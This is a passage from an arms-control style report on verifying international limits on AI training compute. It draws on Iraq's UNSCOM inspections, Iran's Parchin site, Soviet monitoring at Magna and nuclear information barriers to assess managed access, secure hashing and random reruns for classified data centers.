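A government that can't send inspectors can still use its national technical means, which are satellites and other intelligence systems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews how these might detect secret data centers and training runs. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up heat from chips. Customs and financial records can reveal unusual chip purchases. Estimates of a site's power use can be used to roughly estimate how much computing it does.

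These methods work best against large sites. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. It would probably have its own substation and a large cooling plant. A site with 1,000 chips needs 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 American homes, and could fit inside an ordinary office building or factory. So intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding a cluster big enough to match Grok 4 in a few months, but much less chance of finding one just big enough to break the MIRI limit in the same time.

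A determined state can hide larger sites too. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could build underground, release the heat into a lake or river, or put the data center inside a power plant. It could buy chips through shell companies or make its own, and it could divide the work among smaller sites.

At a known site such as El Capitan, power readings can set a rough upper limit on how much computing takes place. The readings would have to be very detailed to distinguish training from inference, and the owner could disguise the pattern of power use. An informant inside could report what the chips were doing. But when the work is classified, an employee who tells a foreign government about it risks prison, so an exclusion would cover the places where informants are hardest to recruit.

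### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

Iraq tried for much of the 1990s to create a national security exclusion that the Security Council had never granted. The council's resolutions required immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any site the inspectors chose. In March 1996 Iraq denied inspectors immediate entry to several sites. More refusals followed, and in June the council condemned the refusals, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry (2016).

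On 22 June 1996 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, reached an agreement with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Iraq promised access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Special procedures for "sensitive" sites let Iraq delay the inspectors' entry and limited the entry team to four people. During the delay, UNSCOM could watch the exits and fly a helicopter overhead.

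Ekéus later told the Iraq Inquiry that these procedures had guaranteed inspections without any loss of control over the sites. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, thought any concession in carrying out a council resolution was a step onto "a slippery slope". The United States and Britain also disliked the agreement.

Iraq soon asked for more limits on inspection. In December 1997 Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, told Aziz that the special procedures had not worked and that Iraq had begun to refuse inspection of some sites even under those procedures. Aziz replied that Iraq divided its sites into five categories, which Butler described in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997).

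| Kind of site | Access that Iraq offered |
|---|---|
| Factories, warehouses and ordinary military camps | Unrestricted |
| National security sites, including those of the Republican Guard and the intelligence agencies | Special procedures, with no entry to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and "sovereign" sites | No inspections and no overflights |
| Civilian sites and private homes | Only with the owner's permission, which Iraq was reluctant to request |
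| Foreign companies and embassies | Whatever UNSCOM could arrange with them directly |

Butler asked for a list or map of the presidential sites so that the council could at least see how much Iraq wanted to exclude. Aziz refused, saying this information would help the United States bomb them. But he accepted larger entry teams and shorter delays at the national security sites. The chief inspector could also enter immediately with an Iraqi official to make sure that nobody moved or burned anything.

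The presidential sites stayed closed until February 1998. According to Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan then negotiated an agreement that opened eight of them, with an American-led attack possibly only days away. Under the agreement's special procedures, senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors.

About 70 inspectors and 20 diplomats visited the sites between 26 March and 2 April. Annan (1998) forwarded their findings in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. The inspectors looked briefly into about 1,000 buildings, often with five or more Iraqis for every inspector. They found no prohibited material, but Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Most of the buildings were empty, and the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared them because it expected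 to be bombed.

Charles Duelfer, who led the inspectors, stressed that the visits were not a search. His team could now say where the boundaries were and what most buildings were for, which would help later inspections, but not what had been inside before February. Iraq also refused to promise 24 hours' notice of boundary changes, because that would have implied a continuing right of access. Duelfer wrote that the two sides had only postponed the question of continuing access.

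By December UNSCOM had concluded that new Iraqi restrictions prevented it from doing its disarmament work, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the inquiry's report. The inspectors left that month, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that UNSCOM thought full access was "highly likely" to uncover prohibited items, and that Iraq's obstruction tended to confirm this. The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had earlier hidden the existence of its biological weapons program. According to the Iraq Inquiry, governments widely assumed in the following years that Saddam Hussein had kept some weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams, eventually under Duelfer, found scattered old munitions but no stockpiles.

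### Parchin

Iran's Parchin military complex is a smaller case, centered on a single group of buildings. Information from IAEA member states, including satellite images, indicated that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 and constructed a building around it. The cylinder appeared to be a chamber for tests with up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Such tests can help a weapons designer check how evenly an explosion compresses the core of a nuclear bomb, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

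The IAEA first asked to visit the location in February 2012. The Security Council had ordered Iran two years earlier to give the agency access without delay to any site it requested, but Iran did not let inspectors in. Over the following years, satellite images appeared to show workers covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and washing large amounts of liquid out of it. They demolished five nearby structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

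In July 2015, as Iran concluded its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, it agreed to let the IAEA view the Parchin site and obtain samples. Iranian staff took the samples under the direction of inspectors who were not physically present, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said the procedure met the agency's standards, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Says Iran Took Samples At Military Site* (2015). Amano visited the building on 20 September, more than three and a half years after the agency first requested access, and saw no cylinder.

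The IAEA could still conclude that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. Iran said that it had always stored chemicals for making explosives there, but the samples contained no traces that would support this, and newly acquired satellite images again indicated that a large cylinder had been in the building in 2000. The samples also contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA could not establish what Iran had done in the building, and it stated that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify the matter.

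The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group that opposed the nuclear deal, blamed the sampling arrangement. FDD (2017) argued that the limited inspection had failed to resolve the issue and made it harder for the IAEA to go back. The delay was probably the more damaging concession, because even a perfect sampling procedure would have come after years of rebuilding.

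A delay that long would be far worse under an AI treaty. In the time between the first request and Amano's visit, 1,000 chips could have reached the MIRI limit about 45 times. A chip also keeps no physical trace of the models it has trained, whereas uranium particles can survive a building's renovation. If the operators had erased the logs, inspectors might learn nothing even from the right machines.

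Iran also withheld information. When the IAEA asked about its computer modeling of explosions, Iran replied that it could not discuss the work, which it said had conventional military uses. The agency concluded from other evidence that Iran had modeled a nuclear device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Iran did allow managed access to the Gchine uranium mine in 2014, and the agency found that the activities there matched what Iran had declared.

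### The case for accepting an exclusion

Supporters of an exclusion can argue that without one there might be no agreement to verify. Johnson's 1967 offer helped bring industrial states into the NPT, and the refusal power in American law helped secure US ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty that left a few military data halls uninspected would still open hundreds of commercial data centers to foreign inspectors, who cannot enter any of them today.

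Daley's account of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks supports accepting some uncertainty. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept, not by scientific calculation. The eventual treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could check well enough, but left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. By the same reasoning, negotiators could accept withheld compute if they set the training limit above what that compute could reach, or capped the number of withheld chips low enough to keep them below the limit.

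The numbers support this argument for a small exclusion and a high limit, but not for an exclusion that the state can enlarge whenever it likes. Iraq's negotiations also suggest that concessions need a firm boundary. The special procedures for sensitive sites secured some cooperation, but within 18 months Iraq was demanding a category of sites that nobody could visit, list or fly over.

Another argument is that intelligence can cover part of the gap, and at Parchin it covered a good deal. Satellite images and information from member states revealed the cylinder, the building and the attempt to clean up. But governments needed access to settle what this evidence meant, and they got it too late. Iran and Iraq were also breaking binding orders when they refused access, so the refusals counted against them. If a treaty allowed the exclusion, the same refusal would break no rule, and the other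 side would have only satellite images as evidence.

Partial verification can also deter cheating, because a government may decide that cheating is too risky even if detection is not certain. The chance of detection depends heavily on how long the violation lasts. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that an informant, a leak or an intelligence agency exposes a secret training run. A four-year run would have about a 59 percent chance of exposure before it finished, while a 29-day run would have less than 2 percent. Late detection, as Daley puts it, "provides information, not a warning". Exposure after the run may be of little use because the state could already have copied the model.

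These odds are only an illustration, and a larger cluster would be easier to discover than a small one. But they suggest that an exclusion does little harm to deterrence if a violation would take years, and a great deal if it would take weeks. The threat of exposure also depends on a clear rule. If the treaty lets each state decide for itself what is military, a leaked document about a large training run may not prove a violation.

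The search of Iraq after 2003 provides some of the best evidence for partial verification. It found that Iraq had not rebuilt its stockpiles after inspectors, who never had full access, supervised the destruction of missiles and biological weapons plants. The inspections, along with sanctions and the threat of force, had apparently restrained Iraq. But the inspections had not reassured the governments that feared Iraq, which helped lead to war. Similarly, a government that could not tell how a rival was using AI chips withheld from inspection might train a larger model of its own, in halls it had also excluded.

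## How does a cleared contractor prepare to host inspectors?

A state that chooses managed access over an exclusion has to let foreign inspectors into a secret site without showing them its secrets. At a privately owned site, much of that work is done by the cleared contractor, a company approved by the government to handle classified information. British officials succeeded at this in rehearsals at nuclear weapons sites, and an American rocket company worked with Soviet inspectors at its gate. Data center operators could copy most of their methods, but those methods were designed for bulky objects, and inspectors of AI work are partly looking for software.

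### What the security rules require

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the US industrial security rules for any company, university or other private body that receives access to classified information. A contractor must appoint a senior manager who is accountable for the site, a facility security officer who directs its protection, and an official who watches for insider threats. A contractor that processes classified information on its own computers also needs a security manager for those systems.

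Cleared contractors are already used to inspections by their own government. Officials may arrive unannounced and examine any area or container that the contractor controls. The contractor must take part to keep its clearance. It must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so and corrected any problems.

The rules define access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information." A foreign inspector who walks between covered racks with the screens off might therefore not have access in the legal sense. An AI hall would probably be a "closed area", a space whose contents are too large or awkward to lock in a safe overnight. If the contractor can't follow a rule during an inspection, it has to request a waiver in writing, propose alternative protection and wait for approval.

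A contractor's staff must report attempts by anyone, foreign or not, to draw information out of cleared employees. An inspector's ordinary questions could look like such an attempt, so the company and the government would need to agree beforehand which questions the treaty allows. If the government agrees, the company's board can formally exclude some senior executives from classified information. An excluded executive could truthfully tell an inspector that he didn't know what the company's machines were doing.

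A cleared contractor may show foreign visitors only the classified information that an approved visit request and any necessary export authorization allow, according to the rules posted on CustomsMobile. For foreigners on long assignments, a handbook posted by the Federation of American Scientists requires a Technology Control Plan. The plan's procedures must be like those of a military host, which appoints an officer to control such visitors' activities. A contractor would probably need a similar plan for inspectors who lived near a data center for years.

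### Who helps the contractor

The Defense Department set up a program in 1990 to help defense sites prepare for treaty inspections, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999). Its members included the Energy and Commerce Departments, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. They ran workshops, trained staff and assessed what inspectors might learn at particular sites.

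The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) describes how the program was supposed to work. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency led it and sent teams to contractors that asked for help. The National Security Agency could supply experts in computer security, and the Defense Intelligence Agency could advise on what images and published material revealed. The part of the Pentagon that funded or administered the contract was responsible for any action affecting the company. If several parts had contracts at the same site, they had to coordinate before anyone contacted the site.

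No public source appears to show whether the program still operates under that name. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency linked to it from its website in February 2013. Its page on the *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate* describes the agency's current role as escorting chemical weapons inspectors at declared Defense Department sites. In June 2025 the agency was looking for companies that could provide arms control advice and training, according to its notice *DTRA Arms Control Advisory and Training Support* (2025). Some of the work evidently continues, but an AI company couldn't assume that the assistance teams of 2009 still exist.

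### The Soviet inspectors at Magna

The defense contractor Hercules had less than seven months to prepare for Soviet inspectors. Its Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty that December, the Soviet Union chose the plant for permanent monitoring. It became the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. That account is part of a history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which handled the inspections for the United States.

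The first Soviet planners visited on 17 February 1988. The plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles a week passed in and out. Hercules and the agency began building a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. The agency also had a single exit road built for all vehicles big enough to carry a missile or its longest stage. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security. The Federation of American Scientists records that General Lajoie, the agency's head, called the previous five months "hectic" and praised the company's cooperation after a difficult start.

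Twenty-two inspectors arrived on 2 July, waited for the American holiday to pass and began work on 5 July. They could stay for up to 13 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*. They watched the traffic, patrolled the fence and inspected vehicles carrying missile stages or cargo declared to be longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. American escorts stayed with them and confirmed their measurements, the Federation of American Scientists notes. Hercules could keep its manufacturing methods private because the inspectors worked outside the plant and only needed to know what left it.

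Most of the recorded problems were practical. The Soviet monitoring building arrived by air in late July, and American officials inspected it at the airport, but the Soviet inspectors couldn't use it until mid-October. A year after the start, contractors still had to build the Soviet warehouse and pave the inspection area, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments didn't settle detailed procedures until December 1989.

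The team leaders met daily at first, but some questions took more than a year to resolve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* explains that when American officials answered Soviet requests, they kept to the treaty and gave Soviet inspectors the same treatment that American inspectors received at the Votkinsk missile plant. An American AI company that made inspections difficult for Chinese inspectors could expect Chinese companies to do the same to American inspectors.

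Magna shows that a private company can run a busy defense plant with foreign inspectors at the gate. It provides less evidence about protecting secrets from visitors who come inside.

### Rehearsals at British nuclear sites

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Britain tested whether it could prove compliance and still protect its secrets. It carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites in a two-year program, a defense minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

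Graham Cooper, who advised the British delegation at the negotiations, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that inspectors in the early rehearsals grew frustrated when they had to fight for every bit of access. They were especially annoyed when they finally got into a building and found it empty. They became more suspicious and made more demands.

British officials responded by letting the inspectors choose which areas to enter. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could pick any 20 percent of the bunkers in a high-security area. They waited while staff covered sensitive features, and other officials checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, officials divided one building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them. The officials covered many of the objects inside, but only those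 too small to conceal anything relevant to a chemical weapons ban. The inspection team included a nuclear scientist but couldn't work out what the building was for.

Cooper argued that this free choice effectively ruled out chemical weapons in any of the bunkers, because the host couldn't predict which ones the inspectors would pick. That claim is too strong for a small violation, since the inspectors would have missed a single bunker of chemical weapons four times out of five. The method works much better against a violation spread across many places.

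The rehearsals were also easier than real inspections. In *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) reviewed more than 40 national trials and noted that each had involved only citizens of the host country. International teams would need interpreters and more detailed procedures. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Jonathan Tucker (2002) writes that trial challenge inspections used teams of only about ten people, while a workshop scenario for a 700-acre chemical complex assumed 30.

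The United States gained some experience hosting foreign visitors in the year before June 1991, when Soviet delegations toured seven American chemical sites, including commercial plants belonging to Akzo in West Virginia and DuPont in New Jersey. The two governments had agreed to these visits, so they didn't test how a company would respond to an accusation.

John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, summed up his country's trials for Tucker's workshop: "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." If he was right, few known sites would need to be excluded outright. But the British teams were showing that sites held no munitions or chemicals, and they could point out that a covered object was too small to matter, an argument that doesn't work for a covered computer.

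### A data center with a classified hall

In this invented example, a treaty gives inspectors managed access to a locked hall on the campus described earlier. The hall holds 2,000 of its building's 20,000 AI chips and serves a Secret military network.

The company's security officer first lists what the treaty allows inspectors to count, measure, photograph and ask. The government must settle any doubtful points, because the company can't decide by itself to disclose classified information. In this example, the inspectors may learn the number of chips in the hall, their serial numbers, their power use and which cables cross the hall's boundary. Staff may refuse to discuss anything else, including the military customer's name.

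The officer then walks the inspectors' route and looks for what they could learn by sight, measurement or conversation. A rack label might show a secret program's name, or a technician might mention that the machines ran all weekend. *Preparing arms control treaty inspection*, a paper for facility managers and security officers, covers an expanded form of operations security, the practice of checking what an outsider could piece together from harmless-looking details. The company could test its preparations by having a cleared engineer from another project play the inspector and report what he worked out.

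| What the inspectors check | What the company can show | What it has to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Every server in the hall, and the inside of a random sample | Labels naming programs, networks or users |
| Serial numbers | The labels on chips in the opened servers | Inventory screens on the secret network |
| Power | Average use over the whole visit, read outside the hall | Hourly readings, which could reveal military demand |
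| Cabling at the boundary | Every cable through the wall and the equipment it reaches next | Encryption keys and settings, and the network's layout |

Staff then hide papers, screens and equipment, much as American hosts may do when the IAEA visits. The servers can keep running. Covering a whole rack would also hide the chips, so the company needs covers that leave the servers visible.

Even when a server is uncovered, inspectors can't see how many chips it contains without opening it. If each holds eight, the hall has 250 servers, and the inspectors could use the British method and choose 50 to open. If ten of the 250 contained more chips than the company had declared, the inspectors would miss all ten only about 10 percent of the time. If only one server had extra chips, they would miss it 80 percent of the time, but one server could add very little to a large training run.

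The inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with the chip maker's sales records. Officials might object that the numbers would help a rival trace the hall's suppliers and tamper with replacement parts. Showing only the serial numbers of chips in the opened servers would reduce that risk, but the inspectors couldn't track the other 1,600 chips.

The power reading is a rough check on the chip count. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the hall should use about 2.8 megawatts at full load. A reading of 5 megawatts would suggest that the hall contains more equipment than the company declared. Inspectors would also examine the cables to see whether fast links join the hall to the other 18,000 chips in the building, which would allow all of them to work on the same training run.

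The company then plans a route that avoids other sensitive rooms, and assigns escorts. If the inspectors worked in pairs, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, a team of ten would need at least five escorts at any time. Some should be engineers, because a security guard might not realize that an answer about network speed revealed something sensitive. The government would also send its own escorts, and it has plenty of experience. The On-Site Inspection Agency escorted 270 foreign teams at American sites in the United States and western Europe under the INF Treaty, according to a fact sheet posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

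The officer also has to decide how much more the company can concede if its first offer doesn't satisfy the inspectors. Cooper recommended working out in advance the smallest part of a room or object that had to stay hidden, then starting with a restrictive offer and relaxing it only as far as that limit. For the hall, the company might first offer to open 25 servers and be ready to open 50, but never agree to turn on a console.

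A rehearsal should include a night shift, interpreters and someone playing an angry inspector. Staff need to practise saying that they don't know an answer and will find out, because guesses caused trouble in the British trials. A host that appeared too helpful also made the inspectors suspect that it was leading them. Rehearsals can remove many small problems. Britain held 21 before it implemented a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and reported "teething difficulties" but none of substance (Hansard, 1993).

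During the visit, escorts note which servers the inspectors opened, what they measured and what the company refused to show. At Votkinsk, the inspectors entered measurements on agreed forms, and each side kept an original of the report. The two sides in a data center inspection could do the same and meet twice a day to settle complaints, as Walker advised. The company would also keep a private record of what each inspector might have seen, which the government might have to classify.

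After the inspectors leave, the officer compares that record with the original assessment. If someone has seen classified information, the company must tell the government. Any weakness, such as a cover that slipped or an escort who talked too much, goes into the plan for the next visit and can form part of the annual self-inspection.

### Remote control and moving workloads

Even if the company follows all these steps, its inspectors may face gaps that Magna's didn't, because engineers can run a large cluster from another city. During a visit, they could remotely stop a training run in one of the commercial halls or delete its logs. To guard against this, the company could freeze administrators' accounts during the visit, with an agreed exception for emergencies, or let inspectors watch the control room. The classified hall is harder because its network is cut off from public ones, so anyone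 who controls it remotely must be at another secure site, perhaps a military base that the treaty doesn't open to inspectors.

Operators can also move workloads between halls. If inspectors visited the campus's five buildings in turn, operators could pause a run in the second building and resume it in the first after the inspectors had left, and the chip counts in both would still be correct. The company could admit inspectors to all five buildings at once, which would take at least five pairs of inspectors and their escorts. It could also preserve the scheduling records that show which job used which machines, but it would have to withhold those from the classified hall.

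Watching the exits of an AI firm would catch very little, though the method suited missile stages at Magna. Even a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up only two terabytes and can leave the building over a cable.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that a chemical weapons inspector can look for a banned substance, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Escorts can't determine which one the chips are training, because that would require technical checks. The article estimates that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continual revision. The company would have to update its plan at least as often, because a new type of server could make the old covers and routes useless.

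### Notice time and cost

Hercules could prepare for months because it knew which plant the inspectors would watch. Britain's *CWC inspection guide* (2001) warned companies that a chemical weapons challenge inspection can last 84 hours and that inspectors may work around the clock. With the 12 hours' notice given for those inspections, data center staff could lock up papers and hang covers they already had, but they couldn't build a partition, obtain a difficult waiver or train enough escorts.

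An AI treaty might give even less political warning of an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger challenge inspections automatically, without an accusation from another state. A company with a classified hall would therefore need an approved plan before the treaty took effect, even if it never expected a visit.

Staff time would be one of the larger costs. A ten-person team working around the clock in pairs would need 15 escorts across three shifts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at frontier developers at $500,000 to $3 million a year. If all 15 escorts earned the lower figure, a week of their time would cost about $144,000. A 30-person team would need 45 escorts.

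Shutting down the machines could cost more. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, closing the 2,000-chip hall for 84 hours would waste $336,000 of computing, and closing the whole building would waste about $3.4 million. Opening 50 servers for two hours each would waste only $1,600. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to design an inspection that keeps most chips running, and the military would want the same for its network.

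Under the INF Treaty, the host country built permanent housing for the inspectors, and the inspecting side paid for it. The complex at Magna, built for 30 Soviet inspectors, cost $1.6 million and had a swimming pool and a tennis court. A figure for what Hercules itself spent does not appear to be readily available. Under its 2009 instruction, the Pentagon offered contractors advice on request and could seek reimbursement when it helped industrial sites outside defense.

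An AI treaty or its implementing law would have to specify whether the government reimburses companies for escorts, covers and lost computing time. A company that had to pay these costs itself would have another reason to ask officials to exclude its site, because an exclusion would spare it nearly all of them.

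## Can classified computing be checked without exposing it?

Escorts and covers let inspectors count the machines in a classified hall, but not find out what those machines compute. That would require an answer drawn from data the inspectors must never see. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because the radiation that identifies a warhead component also reveals part of its design. They can produce an answer without revealing the design, but they have struggled to build a device that both sides trust. The methods proposed for AI face the same difficulty, and the equipment is much more complicated.

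### Measuring a secret object

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons programs under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material's form was still secret. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes that the participants looked for an instrument that could not pick up anything classified, found none, and decided instead to take sensitive measurements behind an information barrier. This is a set of technical and procedural protections that releases only an agreed, unclassified result.

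*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), by American, Russian and IAEA scientists, describes equipment that would check only three things about a container: whether it held plutonium, whether there was less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (as in weapons), and whether the amount of plutonium exceeded an agreed minimum. The equipment would not establish whether the container held a warhead.

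The container goes into a shielded enclosure, where detectors measure its neutrons and gamma rays. A simple computer compares the readings with the agreed limits, and the display shows yes or no. The computer has no hard drive and holds the secret readings in memory that empties when the power goes off. A "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone tries to break in. Inspectors can run the same equipment on unclassified material with all the readings visible. The watchdog has no data connection to the measuring equipment, so that equipment should behave the same way in both modes.

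American scientists built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that they demonstrated the second to a Russian delegation, which chose a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement and saw the system shut down after an attempted breach.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks. To avoid spreading weapons knowledge, Norway played the nuclear-armed host, Britain played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. According to the UK government (2012), they agreed on a single barrier design and each built a prototype. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* reports that they used the barriers successfully in an exercise in June 2009. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, still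 called the field "scientifically unexplored".

### The device both sides have to trust

MacArthur (2001) explained that an information barrier must keep classified information from the inspectors while allowing them to trust that the displayed result reflects what is in the container. The host may suspect a hidden transmitter in a device supplied by the inspectors, while the inspectors may suspect that a device supplied by the host has a hidden switch that turns every answer into a yes. After the device has measured a secret object, the host also has good reason not to let the inspectors take the device apart.

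*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reported that no one had yet authenticated an information barrier. American officials had once certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors could not check it themselves. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) noted that fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

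Designers have mostly responded by making the equipment simpler. Glaser and colleagues used a processor design from the 1970s and stored a warhead's radiation signature as 12 numbers on a punched card. They tested the method on a plutonium ball, which passed all 100 measurements. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) replaces digital processing with analog circuits, because nobody can fully inspect a modern digital chip. It reports that the method rejected depleted uranium presented as weapons material and accepted the genuine item.

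Another design, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divides trust between the two sides by having the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspectors supply its programming. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to compare two objects without recording data about them.

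Modern AI models can't run on 1970s processors, so an AI data center will always contain chips that inspectors can't fully examine. But the checking equipment can be simpler if it sits outside those chips.

### Sealed records, reruns and a short answer

The fullest proposal for checking secret computing comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that a treaty may have to regulate that work in detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss rerunning part of the work to see whether a declaration is true. Applied together to the 2,000-chip hall in the earlier example, their methods might work like this:

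1. Before the secret work starts, engineers from both sides inspect the hall's machines and cables, then seal the equipment and install sensors that detect tampering.
2. A device called a network tap copies the data passing between groups of chips. The host keeps the full copy, and the inspectors receive only a hash of each piece, a short string of characters calculated from the data.
3. The host declares what the hall did, for example that it only answered queries with a finished model.
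4. The inspectors choose pieces of the record at random. The host sends those pieces, encrypted, to a closed data center that both sides have built and guard together, preferably in a neutral country.
5. Computers there recalculate the hashes, rerun the chosen work and compare the results with the record. They release a finding on compliance and delete the secret data.

The hashes commit the host to its records. If the host later changes a single character, the hash will no longer match. The inspectors can't work backwards from the hash to the data, however. Glaser and colleagues use the same technique to show that nobody has altered their punched card. They also add extra characters to the card so that nobody can find its contents by trying every possibility. A military would need to do something similar, because an inspector could otherwise guess a short message such as "yes" and calculate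 its hash to see whether it matched.

The treaty's limit determines how much of the hall's work needs checking. Over 90 days, 2,000 chips provide 4.32 million chip-hours. At the rate used in earlier examples, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, so counting the chips is enough to rule one out. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 690,000 chip-hours, or 16 percent of the hall's total. The host would have to account for more than 84 percent of the hall's chip-hours to show that no such run had taken place.

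Random reruns can do this with little computing. If 16 percent of the records were false, 20 reruns would miss all of them only about 3 percent of the time. Finding illegal fine-tuning would take more reruns, about 215 for the same odds, because further training at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations would use only 1.6 percent of the hall's time. The Trilateral negotiators used a similar standard, choosing sample sizes on the informal assumption that a change in about 1 percent of the monitored material could matter strategically.

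These odds hold only if a rerun exposes every false record. But a host could mix a little hidden training into all of its work and overstate how long the declared work took. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast the declared work should run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list making that estimate as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code written to fool a partial rerun.

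Classified networks are also air-gapped, and Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify such an isolated facility. Couriers could perhaps carry the hashes out on a disk, but inspectors would lose the continuous contact that helps reveal tampering. The method also can't fully check a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. The Pentagon's 2025 awards were for AI agents, which often depend on such tools.

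### The network tap and the joint data center in 2026

The network tap is the AI equivalent of the nuclear information barrier, because both sides have to trust it. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by nacicankaya and four collaborators, describes a design that tries to avoid the need for that trust. Its main parts are passive splitters, pieces of glass without electronics that divide the light in an optical cable. Each side connects its own device, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The host can read every bit sent to the inspectors and confirm that they receive only hashes. Another component overwrites parts of the data where someone could hide a message and evens out the timing, and both sides check its work.

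The team has tested this design only in a software simulation, and there appears to be no public report of a physical version on a working AI cluster, classified or otherwise. The team says most or all of the parts are already on the market. The device guards only against secret messages leaving a cluster and doesn't stop someone from running a forbidden workload inside, which would be the most important violation to detect under a treaty on training.

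Taps between groups of chips would catch more. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install external devices after perhaps several months of focused work, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about difficulty, cost and time. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state will be able to evade both external devices and features built into chips.

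Some of those built-in features already exist. Confidential computing encrypts data while a chip works on it and can confirm to an outsider which program is running. It is available on leading AI chips, but Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious weakness at a military site, where the host would have unsupervised access to the chips for years.

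The joint data center is further off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side would have to trust that the other had not bugged a building full of modern chips, and the nuclear projects never settled that question even for a cabinet of simple electronics. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and judge that states could verify rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort. The mathematics supports their optimism, since hashes and encryption already protect much of the world's communications, but the nuclear record is a reason to expect the hardware to take longer.

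### What a military would still fear

Leaks from the joint data center would probably worry a military most. The host would have to store records of secret work that it might otherwise have deleted, then send some of them to a building it shares with a rival. Harack and colleagues propose locking the data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither could read it alone. The host could also delay sending the records until they were less sensitive. But the researchers concede that no civilian AI data center is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state.

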